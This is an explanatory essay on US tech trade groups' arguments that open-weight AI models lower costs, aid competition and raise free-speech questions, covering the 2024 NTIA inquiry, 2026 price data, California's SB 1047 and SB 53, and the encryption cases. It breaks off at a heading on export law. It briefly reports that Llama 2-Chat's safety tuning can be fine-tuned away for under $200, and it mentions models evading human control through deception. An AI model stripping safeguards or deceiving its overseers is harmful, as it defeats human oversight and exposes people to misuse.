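# Tech trade groups on the benefits of open-weight AI models

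## The trade groups and the 2024 federal inquiry

An open-weight AI model is one that lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Meta, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have all released such models. Many of the best-known systems, including the model behind ChatGPT, are closed, which means their weights are private and people can use them only through a service that the developer or a partner runs.

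Several US technology trade associations, which companies fund to represent their shared interests, argue that open-weight models lower costs, increase competition and protect free expression. Many of these arguments entered the public record in spring 2024 through an inquiry by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The arguments came up again in later disputes, up to the 2026 debate over banning or restricting open-weight models. A single association can represent both companies that sell closed models and companies that give weights away, so it helps to know which companies each one represents.

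### What a downloader can do

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by passing it through a very large set of numerical parameters called weights. Training on many examples sets their values. A customer of a closed model does not receive the weights, but types into a web page or sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and gets answers back. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that this arrangement lets a provider filter harmful requests, restrict outputs, monitor for misuse and revoke access (CNAS, 2024).

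Someone who downloads the weights escapes those controls. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that closed the inquiry, says that a downloader can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for a new purpose. Downloaders can also shrink the model by storing the weights at lower precision, or merge it with other models. These changes typically take much less money and skill than training a model from scratch. Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, but through the API, where the provider can still screen the data. Downloaders can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or bank need not send its records to the developer. They can share the altered version, called a derivative model, with anyone.

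The same access also lets people remove a model's safeguards. NTIA cited a figure of less than $200 for fine-tuning away the safety features of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B while keeping its performance. Developers also can't take back a model once they have released it. Mistral published Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party in control, and even when a hosting site deletes a file, people who already have copies can keep sharing them.

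"Open weights" is narrower than "open source". People can run and change a model with its weights, but to learn how it was made they also need the training data, code and documentation, any of which the developer may withhold. Licences differ too. Google released its Gemma model with a policy that prohibits certain uses, whereas open-source software licences, as usually defined, permit any use.

The Software & Information Industry Association's (SIIA) *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) lists seven levels of access to AI models, taken from a Stanford University policy brief. From least to most open, they are fully closed; hosted access; API access; fine-tuning by API; available weights; weights, data and code with restrictions on use; and weights, data and code without restrictions. Open-weight models are therefore at the fifth level.

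### The inquiry and its timetable

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.6 required the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA, to consult the State Department and the public on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and then to send the president a report with policy recommendations.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), and could be used in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples were models that could substantially help non-experts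 make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

The inquiry's remit left out much of what people download. NTIA acknowledged that it excluded many highly capable open-weight models because they had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The trade associations mostly wrote about open models in general. SIIA noted that many of the questions, and many of its own answers, did the same, while the order's term was more precise. Evidence that a small open model benefits a start-up does not necessarily support releasing a very large one with dangerous abilities.

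On 21 February 2024, NTIA (2024) announced its request for comment. The formal text appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February under docket number NTIA-2023-0009. Commenters had thirty days, until 27 March, to respond.

NTIA's inquiry had nine numbered questions, most in several parts. The agency asked how to define "open" and "widely available", how the risks of released weights compare with those of private ones, and how released weights affect competition, research, safety and national security. It also asked what changes when a developer publishes data or code as well, which tests and safeguards work, and whether anyone can regain control of weights already in circulation. A question on law and business covered licences and lessons from open-source software. In two questions on policy, NTIA asked about the role of government and of the sites that host models, and whether an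 amount of computation, such as the order's cutoff of 10²⁶ operations, would remain a useful measure of risk. The last question was an invitation to comment on anything else. NTIA did not mention free speech in any of the questions, although it asked about human rights in one part.

NTIA's introduction to the inquiry already contained much of the industry's case. Before turning to the risks, the agency wrote in the Federal Register that open models could help less resourced actors to grow, promote competition in downstream markets and make outside scrutiny easier. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's general business federation, approvingly quoted the line about less resourced actors. SIIA cited the same introduction in a footnote to its statement that openness had already been a catalyst for research and innovation. Where the two groups relied on the introduction, they were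 repeating the agency's own claims, which should not count twice as evidence.

Thirteen days before the comment deadline, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, SIIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Enterprise Cloud Coalition asked NTIA for at least 60 more days. Their request, the Chamber's *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024), dated 14 March, cited the breadth of the questions and the difficulty of defining "open" properly. NTIA refused. The Chamber complained in its filing that business could therefore give only "limited feedback", and that the agency risked overlooking issues and data. The filing is short and argues mostly from principle. A 60-day extension would have moved the deadline to 26 May, and NTIA published its report in July.

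Counts of the written comments differ. NTIA (2024) reported 332 on 5 April and repeated that figure in July. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362. The Initiative is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and it was then working on one for AI. Neither organization explains the difference. Late filings might account for some of it, since NTIA's report cites a response that the federal cybersecurity agency dated May 2024, but this is a guess.

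### The associations and their members

Seven associations matter most to the argument, and two of them have names that are easy to confuse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has members in every part of the economy. Chamber of Progress is a separate, much younger technology group that describes itself as centre-left and whose corporate partners have included Google and Amazon.

CCIA has campaigned on technology policy for more than fifty years. NetChoice, an association of internet businesses, described its mission as making the internet "safe for free enterprise and for free expression" in its *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a comment to the White House science office. BSA, or the Software Alliance, represents makers of business software. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents software and internet firms as well as hardware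 companies, including chipmakers such as Intel. In 2024, SIIA reported roughly 375 member companies, including academic publishers, financial-data firms and software makers, and described them as both developers and users of AI.

At the time of the inquiry, Google and Meta both belonged to CCIA and NetChoice, and Microsoft belonged to BSA. The three companies had somewhat different interests. Meta had made its Llama models freely downloadable. Google sold access to its closed Gemini models and published the smaller Gemma. Microsoft had released open weights of its own while backing OpenAI, which sold closed models, and in 2023 it also agreed to offer Llama 2 to its cloud customers. A cloud provider can rent out computers to run either kind of model, and NTIA quoted a Microsoft spokesperson who told Reuters that a choice of models would help extend the company's position as "the go-to cloud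 platform for AI work".

The companies also filed their own comments, and their positions differed. According to summaries compiled by the Open Source Initiative, Meta told NTIA that the broad availability of American open models serves the national interest, while Google asked for a rigorous and holistic assessment of benefits and risks. Google called the benefits profound but warned, in a passage that NTIA quoted, that the use of open models could accelerate harms such as deepfake imagery and disinformation. An association with both companies as members has good reason to defend a developer's freedom to choose between open and closed models, and less reason to champion openness itself. Memberships change, however, so the groups' 2024 members may not be their members in late 2026.

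### Who filed, and what each group asked for

Five of the seven associations certainly filed. BSA (2024) dated its submission 26 March, SIIA dated its own 27 March, and CCIA (2024) announced a filing the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce posted its comments on its website on 2 April. ITI's filing is known from the Open Source Initiative's list, which summarises it in a sentence.

Neither Chamber of Progress nor NetChoice is known to have filed comments in the inquiry. Neither appears in the Initiative's list or in the 286 endnotes of NTIA's report. They may still have filed, because the Initiative listed only some of the comments and the endnotes also omit ITI, which did file. The public docket at Regulations.gov would show whether they did. Their known arguments about open weights were made outside this inquiry.

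NetChoice also wrote to the Commerce Department that spring, but its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), dated 22 April, responded to a different proposal, on malicious cyber activity, in a different docket.

The five associations that filed comments agreed on many points, some of which almost all other commenters also supported. BSA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce both urged NTIA to consider marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model's weights adds to what people can already do with closed models, existing open models and other tools. Meta, Microsoft and many academic and civil-society commenters did the same, and NTIA recorded general agreement on the approach.

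The definition of a dual-use model mattered more to the trade groups because it determined whose products the government would monitor. CCIA warned that without a clear boundary, open development would become "effectively impossible" in the United States for all but the best-funded developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told NTIA to keep the order's wording and objected to measuring risk by computing operations.

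SIIA went further, arguing that a language model above the size limit should not count as dual-use if its safeguards made it extremely difficult to adapt for weapons, cyberattacks or escaping human control. Although the order states that safeguards do not exempt a model, SIIA replied that this clause must be read together with the phrase "could be easily modified". This reading is defensible, but for an open-weight model it depends on safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and the $200 figure for Llama 2 suggests that developers did not yet have them.

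Not every association treated full release as the goal. SIIA listed staged release and limits on who may obtain the weights among the ways to reduce risk, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that a developer can have valid reasons to withhold code, data or weights. The groups also used terms loosely. Although the inquiry was about weights, the Chamber praised "open-source technology" and CCIA wrote of "public innovation". Where a group bases a claim about open weights on the record of open-source software, the comparison needs some care because users of open-source software also get the source code.

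The trade groups' requests differed mainly in how firmly they were worded. BSA made the plainest request, asking NTIA to avoid restricting the availability of open models, base any policy about their risks on empirical evidence, and encourage safeguards, according to the Open Source Initiative's summary. In its statement, CCIA asked regulators to distinguish dual-use models clearly from others and not to "put a thumb on the scale" for either closed or open development. SIIA wanted the government to assess models by their particular risks, with the degree of openness as one factor, instead of sorting them in advance by computing power or by whether the weights are public. The Open Source Initiative reported that ITI also favoured a risk-based approach, because models pose different degrees of risk, and wanted everyone along the AI supply chain to help manage those risks. The U.S. Chamber of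 Commerce asked NTIA to base its decisions on "sound science and not unsubstantiated concerns" that open models endanger society.

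## The cost and competition arguments

In the trade groups' economic argument, a firm that downloads a model doesn't have to pay to train one. It can use cheap models for easy tasks and expensive ones only where it needs them, and it can change supplier if a price rises or a service closes. These savings and options make AI products cheaper to build, so more firms can sell them. Under this argument, limits on releasing weights would harm small firms most and leave the market to the richest developers. Each association supplied parts of the argument, mostly as reasoning with few figures.

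### From training costs to market power

SIIA wrote to NTIA in 2024 that open-weight models could let researchers and downstream developers, who build products on somebody else's model, create applications "without having to front the enormous capital costs" of developing one. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of NTIA's July 2024 report, put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million. But a start-up that uses GPT-4 through an API avoids that cost too. Having the weights gives it more freedom to alter the model. SIIA acknowledged that closed developers offer some of this freedom through fine-tuning services, although they may limit how much a customer can change.

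In BSA's blog post *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem*, chief executive Victoria Espinel wrote that companies with more alternatives need not send every job to the most expensive model. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), an alert to businesses from the law firm Cooley, describes some companies already adding open-weight models to the ones they use, as fees rise and many everyday tasks prove not to need the strongest systems. Closed developers also sell small, cheap models, so a firm could follow Espinel's advice without using open-weight ones. This argument for open weights therefore depends on whether they are cheaper than closed models of similar quality.

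Espinel also argued that open models guard against reliance on a single model or platform. This risk was apparent in June 2026, when the industry was still reeling from an export restriction that had effectively banned Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 as the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, according to Lambert (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. Nobody can switch off a copy of the weights that a firm already holds. NTIA added that a large developer may cut off API access to a start-up that threatens to compete with it. A firm that changes models still has to retest its product, though, and it can also switch from one closed supplier to another.

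The best examples of switching to open models come from start-ups. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes Lindy, which sells an AI assistant and announced that it was switching from Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet to the open DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also mentions a founder whose personal AI bill fell from $800 a month to zero. Both examples are anecdotes, and the founder's figure presumably excludes the cost of the computer.

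SIIA told NTIA that open weights help to reduce market concentration "in downstream development", which is a narrower claim than saying they reduce it in AI as a whole. BSA was less specific, saying in July 2024 that it had told the agency open models can "increase competition".

Chamber of Progress (2024) gave the fullest version of these arguments in a letter of 12 July to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which had held a workshop on AI competition at Stanford. The group argued that an abundance of models, "both open and closed", keeps the market competitive, and that start-ups can build on them to cut costs and launch products sooner. It said licensing requirements, compulsory audits and heavy fines would keep smaller firms out. It also used competition to argue against some antitrust enforcement, objecting to a presumption against mergers and to "excessive scrutiny" of venture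 capital. Its example of industry widening access was Anthropic's Claude API, a closed product.

CCIA warned NTIA that open development might survive only at the best-funded developers if the government failed to draw a clear line between dual-use models and others. A clear and narrow limit would meet that objection. BSA took a broader position. Espinel wrote that restricting the use of open models would raise costs and reduce competition, and a BSA policy filing dated 2 December 2026 argued that organisations need to remain able to choose between open and closed models. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported the association's view that lower costs and other benefits reach firms across industry sectors. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), published by Brookings, which is outside the industry,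 also argues that rules penalising open weights would privilege closed systems in the United States.

### The evidence in the filings

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave NTIA some of the few statistics in the trade groups' economic case. Citing its own 2023 report on small business, it wrote that 87% of small businesses believe technology platforms have helped them operate more efficiently, and that 71% plan to adopt the latest technology, including AI. Neither figure is specific to open-weight models. A shop owner who takes card payments through an app could count towards the 87%, and one who plans to subscribe to ChatGPT could count towards the 71%.

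Chamber of Progress had a similar problem with its claim that the prospect of civil penalties deters investors from AI start-ups. It cited a 2019 Copia Institute paper on the legal rules for internet intermediaries, such as sites that host users' posts. Investors may well react to AI liability in the same way, but the paper couldn't have shown this because it came out years before that market existed.

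This doesn't make the argument wrong. In 2024 there was little to measure, but by late 2026 there were prices to compare.

### Prices and capability in late 2026

Two organisations with a stake in open models published comparisons that autumn. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) in September. Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing weights, released *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) on 30 November.

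*Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account by 凤凰网 of a Hugging Face report, gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, an open model, and $50 for Claude Fable 5, a closed one. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At those prices, a firm that generates 500 million output tokens a month would pay $2,200 for the open model and $25,000 for the closed one.

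Other comparisons give a smaller saving. Alderson (2026), in *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)*, compared GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Opus, which he considered its real competitors, and put its price at 15–20% of theirs. At his figure of $25 per million tokens for the closed companies, the same firm would pay $12,500 and save $10,300 by switching. Mozilla compared the best open model with the top-ranked closed model on an index of general ability and found that the open one cost 60% as much.

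| Models compared | Open price as a share of closed price | Difference in ability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5, output tokens | 9% | GLM-5.2 ahead on a web-page design test | 凤凰网 |
| GLM-5.2 and Opus or GPT | 15–20% | A "genuine competitor" on multi-step tasks | Alderson |
| Leading open model and Claude Fable 5 | 30% | Open model two index points behind | Mozilla |
| Best open model and closed leader | 60% | Open model three index points behind | Mozilla |
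| GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5, cost per software task | 30% | 69% of tasks solved against 70% | 凤凰网 |

Open models were cheaper in every row of the table, which supports the trade groups' cost argument. The savings depend on which closed model the customer would otherwise have bought, and few firms were buying the most expensive one for everything.

Hugging Face estimated that open models matched closed ones within two to five months, and Mozilla put the delay at about four. But the gap varied widely by type of work. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, while most of the other open models scored below 10%. Mozilla reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the facts hidden in a very long text and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. A company that writes web pages could switch to an open model and notice little difference, but a laboratory or a law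 firm might not be able to.

### What list prices leave out

Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs to finish a job. Hugging Face's software test gets closer to what a customer pays because it measured the average cost per task, which was $3.99 for GLM-5.3 and $13.41 for Claude Fable 5. Allowing for failed attempts, each solved task cost about $5.80 with GLM-5.3 and $19.20 with Claude Fable 5. If the ratio between the average costs per task held for the firm with the $25,000 bill, switching would still save it a large amount, but it would pay around $7,400, more than three times the $2,200 that list prices for GLM-5.2 suggest.

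List prices also apply only when somebody else runs the model. The $4.40 buys access to a hosted service, so the customer's text goes to the host, much as it would with a closed model. A hospital that wants to keep its records on its own machines has to buy or rent the hardware and pay people to maintain it. Low list prices and control over data are both benefits of open weights, but a customer doesn't usually get both from the same arrangement. Smaller hardware also means a weaker model. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

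Mozilla's survey of developers, run with the research firm SlashData, found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Open models reached production, meaning use in a live product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Asked about obstacles, 27% of developers named the cost of infrastructure or computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. Mozilla blames the shortfall on poor tools rather than budgets, because larger companies did no better at getting open models into production. This weakens the claim that open weights help small firms compete with large ones, since small firms tend to lack staff who can run a model. Hosted open models avoid much of this trouble but make the firm dependent on a host.

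Open-model prices can also rise. DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times on 16 August 2026, the first such rise for an open model that Mozilla recorded. Where the licence allows it, other companies can host the same weights and charge less than the developer, a protection that customers of closed models don't have. Competition from open models may also lower the prices of closed ones. Alderson estimated, from what he called napkin maths, that closed developers earned a gross margin of perhaps 90% over the cost of computing. If he is roughly right, they have plenty of room to cut prices, which would also benefit customers who never use an open model. The trade groups could fairly count those savings too, although nobody has measured them.

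### Competition among whom?

NTIA accepted part of the competition argument in July 2024. It wrote that open weights lower the cost of entry for firms that sell applications and may make that market more competitive. It called the effect on the market for the most advanced models "uncertain" and thought a substantial effect was unlikely, because a few companies control the computing power and skilled staff. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on processors that year. By comparison, the government's planned research resource for academics had a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

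The agency also saw a risk that open weights would make the market look more competitive than it is. Hugging Face's report from summer 2026 gives some support for this concern. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, 1.5% of the site's model repositories had 99.2% of the downloads. The number of models available is therefore a poor guide to how many developers have real customers.

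The trade groups largely agreed with NTIA about the bottleneck. Chamber of Progress told the Justice Department that access to computing was the biggest bottleneck in the AI supply chain, and asked for faster permits for chip factories and public computing for researchers. In a separate letter on AI competition, SIIA listed the cost of computing, access to data and the need for skilled staff as possible barriers to entry, though it also described the market as highly competitive. So there is little dispute that weights alone don't let a newcomer train a rival to the largest models. Chinese developers with open models have complicated this since 2024 by coming within months of the leaders. They show that a developer can release its models openly and still compete near the top, but they were well funded and trained their own models.

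A large company can also give weights away to weaken its rivals. If Meta makes a good model free, companies that depend on selling models will find it harder to charge for theirs, while Meta earns its money elsewhere. NTIA described how an early free release could spread a company's technology, push competitors out and create chances to charge for licences later. It quoted a comment from the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups that a developer might withdraw its openness once smaller firms depended on it. Chipmakers have a different motive. Nvidia and AMD published more new model repositories in 2026 than any other company, and Hugging Face observed that many were tuned to their own chips and showcased the hardware.

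A start-up can still benefit while the free model lasts, but an association's claim to speak for small firms needs checking against who gains. Claims from the other side need the same check, since companies that sell closed models profit from limits on open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out.

### Which models produce the savings

Most proposals to restrict weights would not affect most models. The Center for AI Policy, a safety advocacy group, asks the government in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) to keep only the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. If firms get their savings from small models, such a limit would cost them little.

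Download figures seem to support this reply, but they are a poor measure of economic value. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than one billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads up to summer 2026, and those with more than 100 billion accounted for 1%. But one hosting company can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers, while an automated test may download a tiny model every day. Mozilla's usage figures lead to a different conclusion. On OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 had open weights, and DeepSeek received more requests than any other developer.

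The savings in the price comparisons above come from models that nearly match the best closed models. If abilities in programming and research go along with abilities in hacking or biology, a danger threshold would be most likely to cover these same models. The reply therefore works well for a small business with a customer-service chatbot, but much less well for a software company replacing Claude Fable 5.

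### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California legislators tried to set a threshold that would spare small firms. Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill was before the Assembly when Chamber of Progress wrote to the Justice Department. The group's letter didn't mention the bill, but it warned about burdens that included audits and penalties. Chamber of Progress and CCIA opposed the bill.

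The final bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Wiener and the bill's sponsors answered the complaint about start-ups by citing the $100 million figure, since a company that can spend that much on one training run is not small. The cost threshold was about what NTIA said GPT-4 had cost.

Industry opponents had a better argument about derivative models. Start-ups build on weights that larger companies release, and those companies might stop releasing them if they were held responsible for what others did with altered copies. Exempting start-ups doesn't solve this. Amendments to the bill addressed some of the problem. Legislators required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. In August they replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar standard of reasonable care,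 dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. They also shifted responsibility to a company that fine-tuned somebody else's model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Below that level the original developer still had to take reasonable care over derivatives. The amendments thus protected start-ups from direct duties but left larger companies with a reason to hesitate before releasing weights. The bill never took effect, so it is impossible to know how many would have held back.

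Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He mentioned the risk to innovation, but his main objection was that the bill looked only at the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A cost threshold high enough to reassure start-ups can also miss capable models, and DeepSeek's V3 soon lent some support to his objection. Alderson notes that V3 reportedly cost under $6 million to train, far below the bill's floor.

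A year later Newsom signed Wiener's Senate Bill 53. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced the training-cost test with one based on company size, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law has no shutdown requirement, mandatory outside audit or duty of care over derivative models, so a large company that releases weights is not responsible under the law for what a start-up builds on them.

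## The free-expression argument

Lower costs and more competition are reasons for a government not to restrict open-weight models, but the free-expression argument implies that the US Constitution may forbid such restrictions.

The free-expression argument can take three forms. One is that publishing weights is itself speech, which the First Amendment protects from government interference. Another is that a ban on publishing them would be a prior restraint, a bar on speech before it happens, which courts rarely allow. The third, more practical than legal, is that people who run a model on their own computers can write and read without a company's content rules or monitoring.

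### Who made the argument

The fullest legal case before NTIA in 2024 came from the Abundance Institute, a non-profit rather than a trade association. In its *Public Interest Comment*, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) argued that people who publish weights have "a protected speech interest in doing so". They also saw speech interests for the sites that host weights, the companies that rent out computers to run them, app developers and users. They did not use the term "prior restraint". A civil-society letter led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights non-profit, also warned that export controls on publishing weights could raise First Amendment problems.

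NetChoice's stated mission includes free expression, but its *Comment for the Record*, sent to the White House science office in October 2025, did not argue that model weights are speech (Hedger, 2025). Hedger listed the government's report on open weights among many Biden-era policies to review and possibly rescind. He also criticised export controls on chips and model weights, arguing that American firms gain data, users and influence by expanding abroad. He mentioned free speech in that argument only as one of the American standards these firms could spread.

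NetChoice's later First Amendment arguments could apply to closed models as well as open ones. In 2026 NetChoice objected on free-speech grounds to the government taking stakes in AI labs. It praised a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law out of concern for developers' editorial discretion. In July, NetChoice (2026) told the Federal Trade Commission that the First Amendment protects "editorial design choices" in AI systems.

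CCIA and Chamber of Progress based their 2024 arguments for open models on definitions and competition, although they may have made a free-expression argument elsewhere. A July 2026 industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, came closer to the practical side of that argument by calling for Americans to have more control over the technology they rely on.

### The encryption cases

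The legal claims rest mainly on two cases from the 1990s, when the government restricted the export of strong encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department classed the program as a munition and said he did. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that his source code was speech. Source code is the text of a program as people write it. Other software converts it into object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs.

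By the time the Ninth Circuit heard the government's appeal, the Commerce Department had taken over export controls on encryption. Its rules treated posting encryption software online as an export if foreigners could reach it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges sided with Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose First Amendment protection just because it can also operate a computer. They ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint because it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked procedural safeguards.

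The judges called their holding narrow. They wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and they took no position on object code. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, which most people want to use rather than discuss.

On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but that panel never ruled. The government settled and let Bernstein post his code, according to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have cited its reasoning.

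Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but said an electronic version could need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government had just amended the export rule, so the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rule was valid. It also wrote that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech.

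Castro (2024) drew a policy lesson from the same period in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He argued that controls on encryption failed to keep it from bad actors while hurting American users and businesses. His example was Phil Zimmermann, who published the encryption program PGP in 1991 and was investigated by the government, which brought no case. Castro's only point about speech was that some governments might restrict the sharing of weights to limit speech.

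The comparison is weaker for the largest AI models. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, so another cryptographer could have written something similar, whereas few organisations can afford to train a model like GPT-4. But once a foreign developer has released an equally capable model, a US ban has the same weakness as the encryption controls.

### Whether weights are speech

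Both appeals courts ruled on source code, which people write and read. Chilson and Whitehair instead compared weights to object code and relied on the 1996 district court decision. That judge had reasoned that object code, like the holes in a player-piano roll, is protected even though only a machine reads it. The appeals judges declined to endorse that reasoning in 1999, and Rozenshtein calls it a mistake that later courts have avoided.

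Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that weights are mainly instructions to a computer for turning an input into an output. A programmer can read and follow a short program, but even a skilled engineer can't understand billions of numbers by reading them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), which helped lead the civil-society letter, acknowledged in its filing that weights "are not directly human-readable". *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against First Amendment protection.

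Rozenshtein argues that a set of weights doesn't count as speech just because people can learn something from it. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who noted that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, almost everything would be speech.

Some cases are harder. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and the judges in *Bernstein* relied on evidence of how cryptographers used code. A scientist who publishes a small model so that others can check a finding would have a better claim than a company releasing a product. Rozenshtein also accepts that someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still restrict the release for a good enough reason unrelated to the protest. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model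 Weights* (October 2026), Vagle still called it unclear whether weights are speech.

### Testing a ban on a dangerous model

Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes restrict them because of what they do. Courts usually judge such rules by intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than necessary. Rozenshtein recounts how an appeals court used this approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), treating a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs as speech but still upholding an order against distributing it.

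If Congress banned publishing the weights of any model that tests had shown could give non-experts substantial help in making a biological weapon, a court would ask whether the ban was aimed at the model's abilities or at a message. This ban would be aimed at what people could do with the model. A ban on models that criticise the government would be aimed at a message, so it would face strict scrutiny, a much harder test to pass, and would almost certainly fail.

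An opponent could reply that a language model gives this help by producing text, so the rule depends on what the text says. Chilson and Whitehair made the related argument that strict scrutiny should apply if the government requires models to answer prompts in ways it prefers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 reply to critics of California's SB 1047, argues that a model's outputs are generally not any person's expression. It adds that courts have long allowed limits on some dangerous speech, such as speech that materially assists foreign terrorists. Courts have not yet settled this point for AI models, and it could determine which test applies.

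Under intermediate scrutiny, the government could easily show an important interest. The Supreme Court has accepted preserving access to broadcast television as an important interest, and preventing mass deaths is at least as important.

Providing the evidence would be harder. The judges in *Junger* wrote that the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule must reduce them directly and materially. Test results for the particular model would help to show this, but a general fear of AI would not be enough. The government would also have to address marginal risk. If people could already download an equally capable model from abroad, the ban might prevent very little harm. The government would probably be most likely to lose on this point.

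The court would then consider whether the ban restricted far more than the danger requires, though the ban need not be the mildest rule possible. A ban limited to publishing the weights of models that fail the test would still let developers publish research papers and source code and sell access through an API. A ban on every model above a computing threshold would be harder to defend because it would cover large models with no dangerous abilities. The Lawfare article gives other examples of rules that might fail, such as one under which officials rejected every developer's safety certificate without reading it.

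A narrow ban backed by good evidence would therefore probably survive, even if the court accepted that weights are speech.

### Licences and prior restraint

A rule with a good purpose can still be unlawful because of how officials apply it. If weights count as speech, requiring developers to get permission before each release is a prior restraint, whereas a law in which Congress defines what nobody may publish and courts punish violations afterwards usually is not.

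The judges in *Bernstein* took their requirements for licensing from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Officials must decide within a short, fixed period, and applicants must be able to get a quick ruling from a court. The censor must also go to court and prove its case, although the judges noted disagreement about whether this applies to every licensing scheme. The encryption rules failed the first two requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court.

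The government can also defend a prior restraint on national-security grounds, but it must prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. It did not attempt this in *Bernstein*. A model that might help somebody make a weapon after months of laboratory work could be very dangerous without meeting the requirement of immediate damage.

Procedural safeguards are an easier route. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, even though the status of weights under the First Amendment is unclear. These protections need not defeat the purpose of a safety rule, since officials could still have time to test a model before its release. Officials would have to meet a deadline and apply clear criteria, and a developer who disagreed with their decision could ask a judge to review it.

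### Export law and published weights

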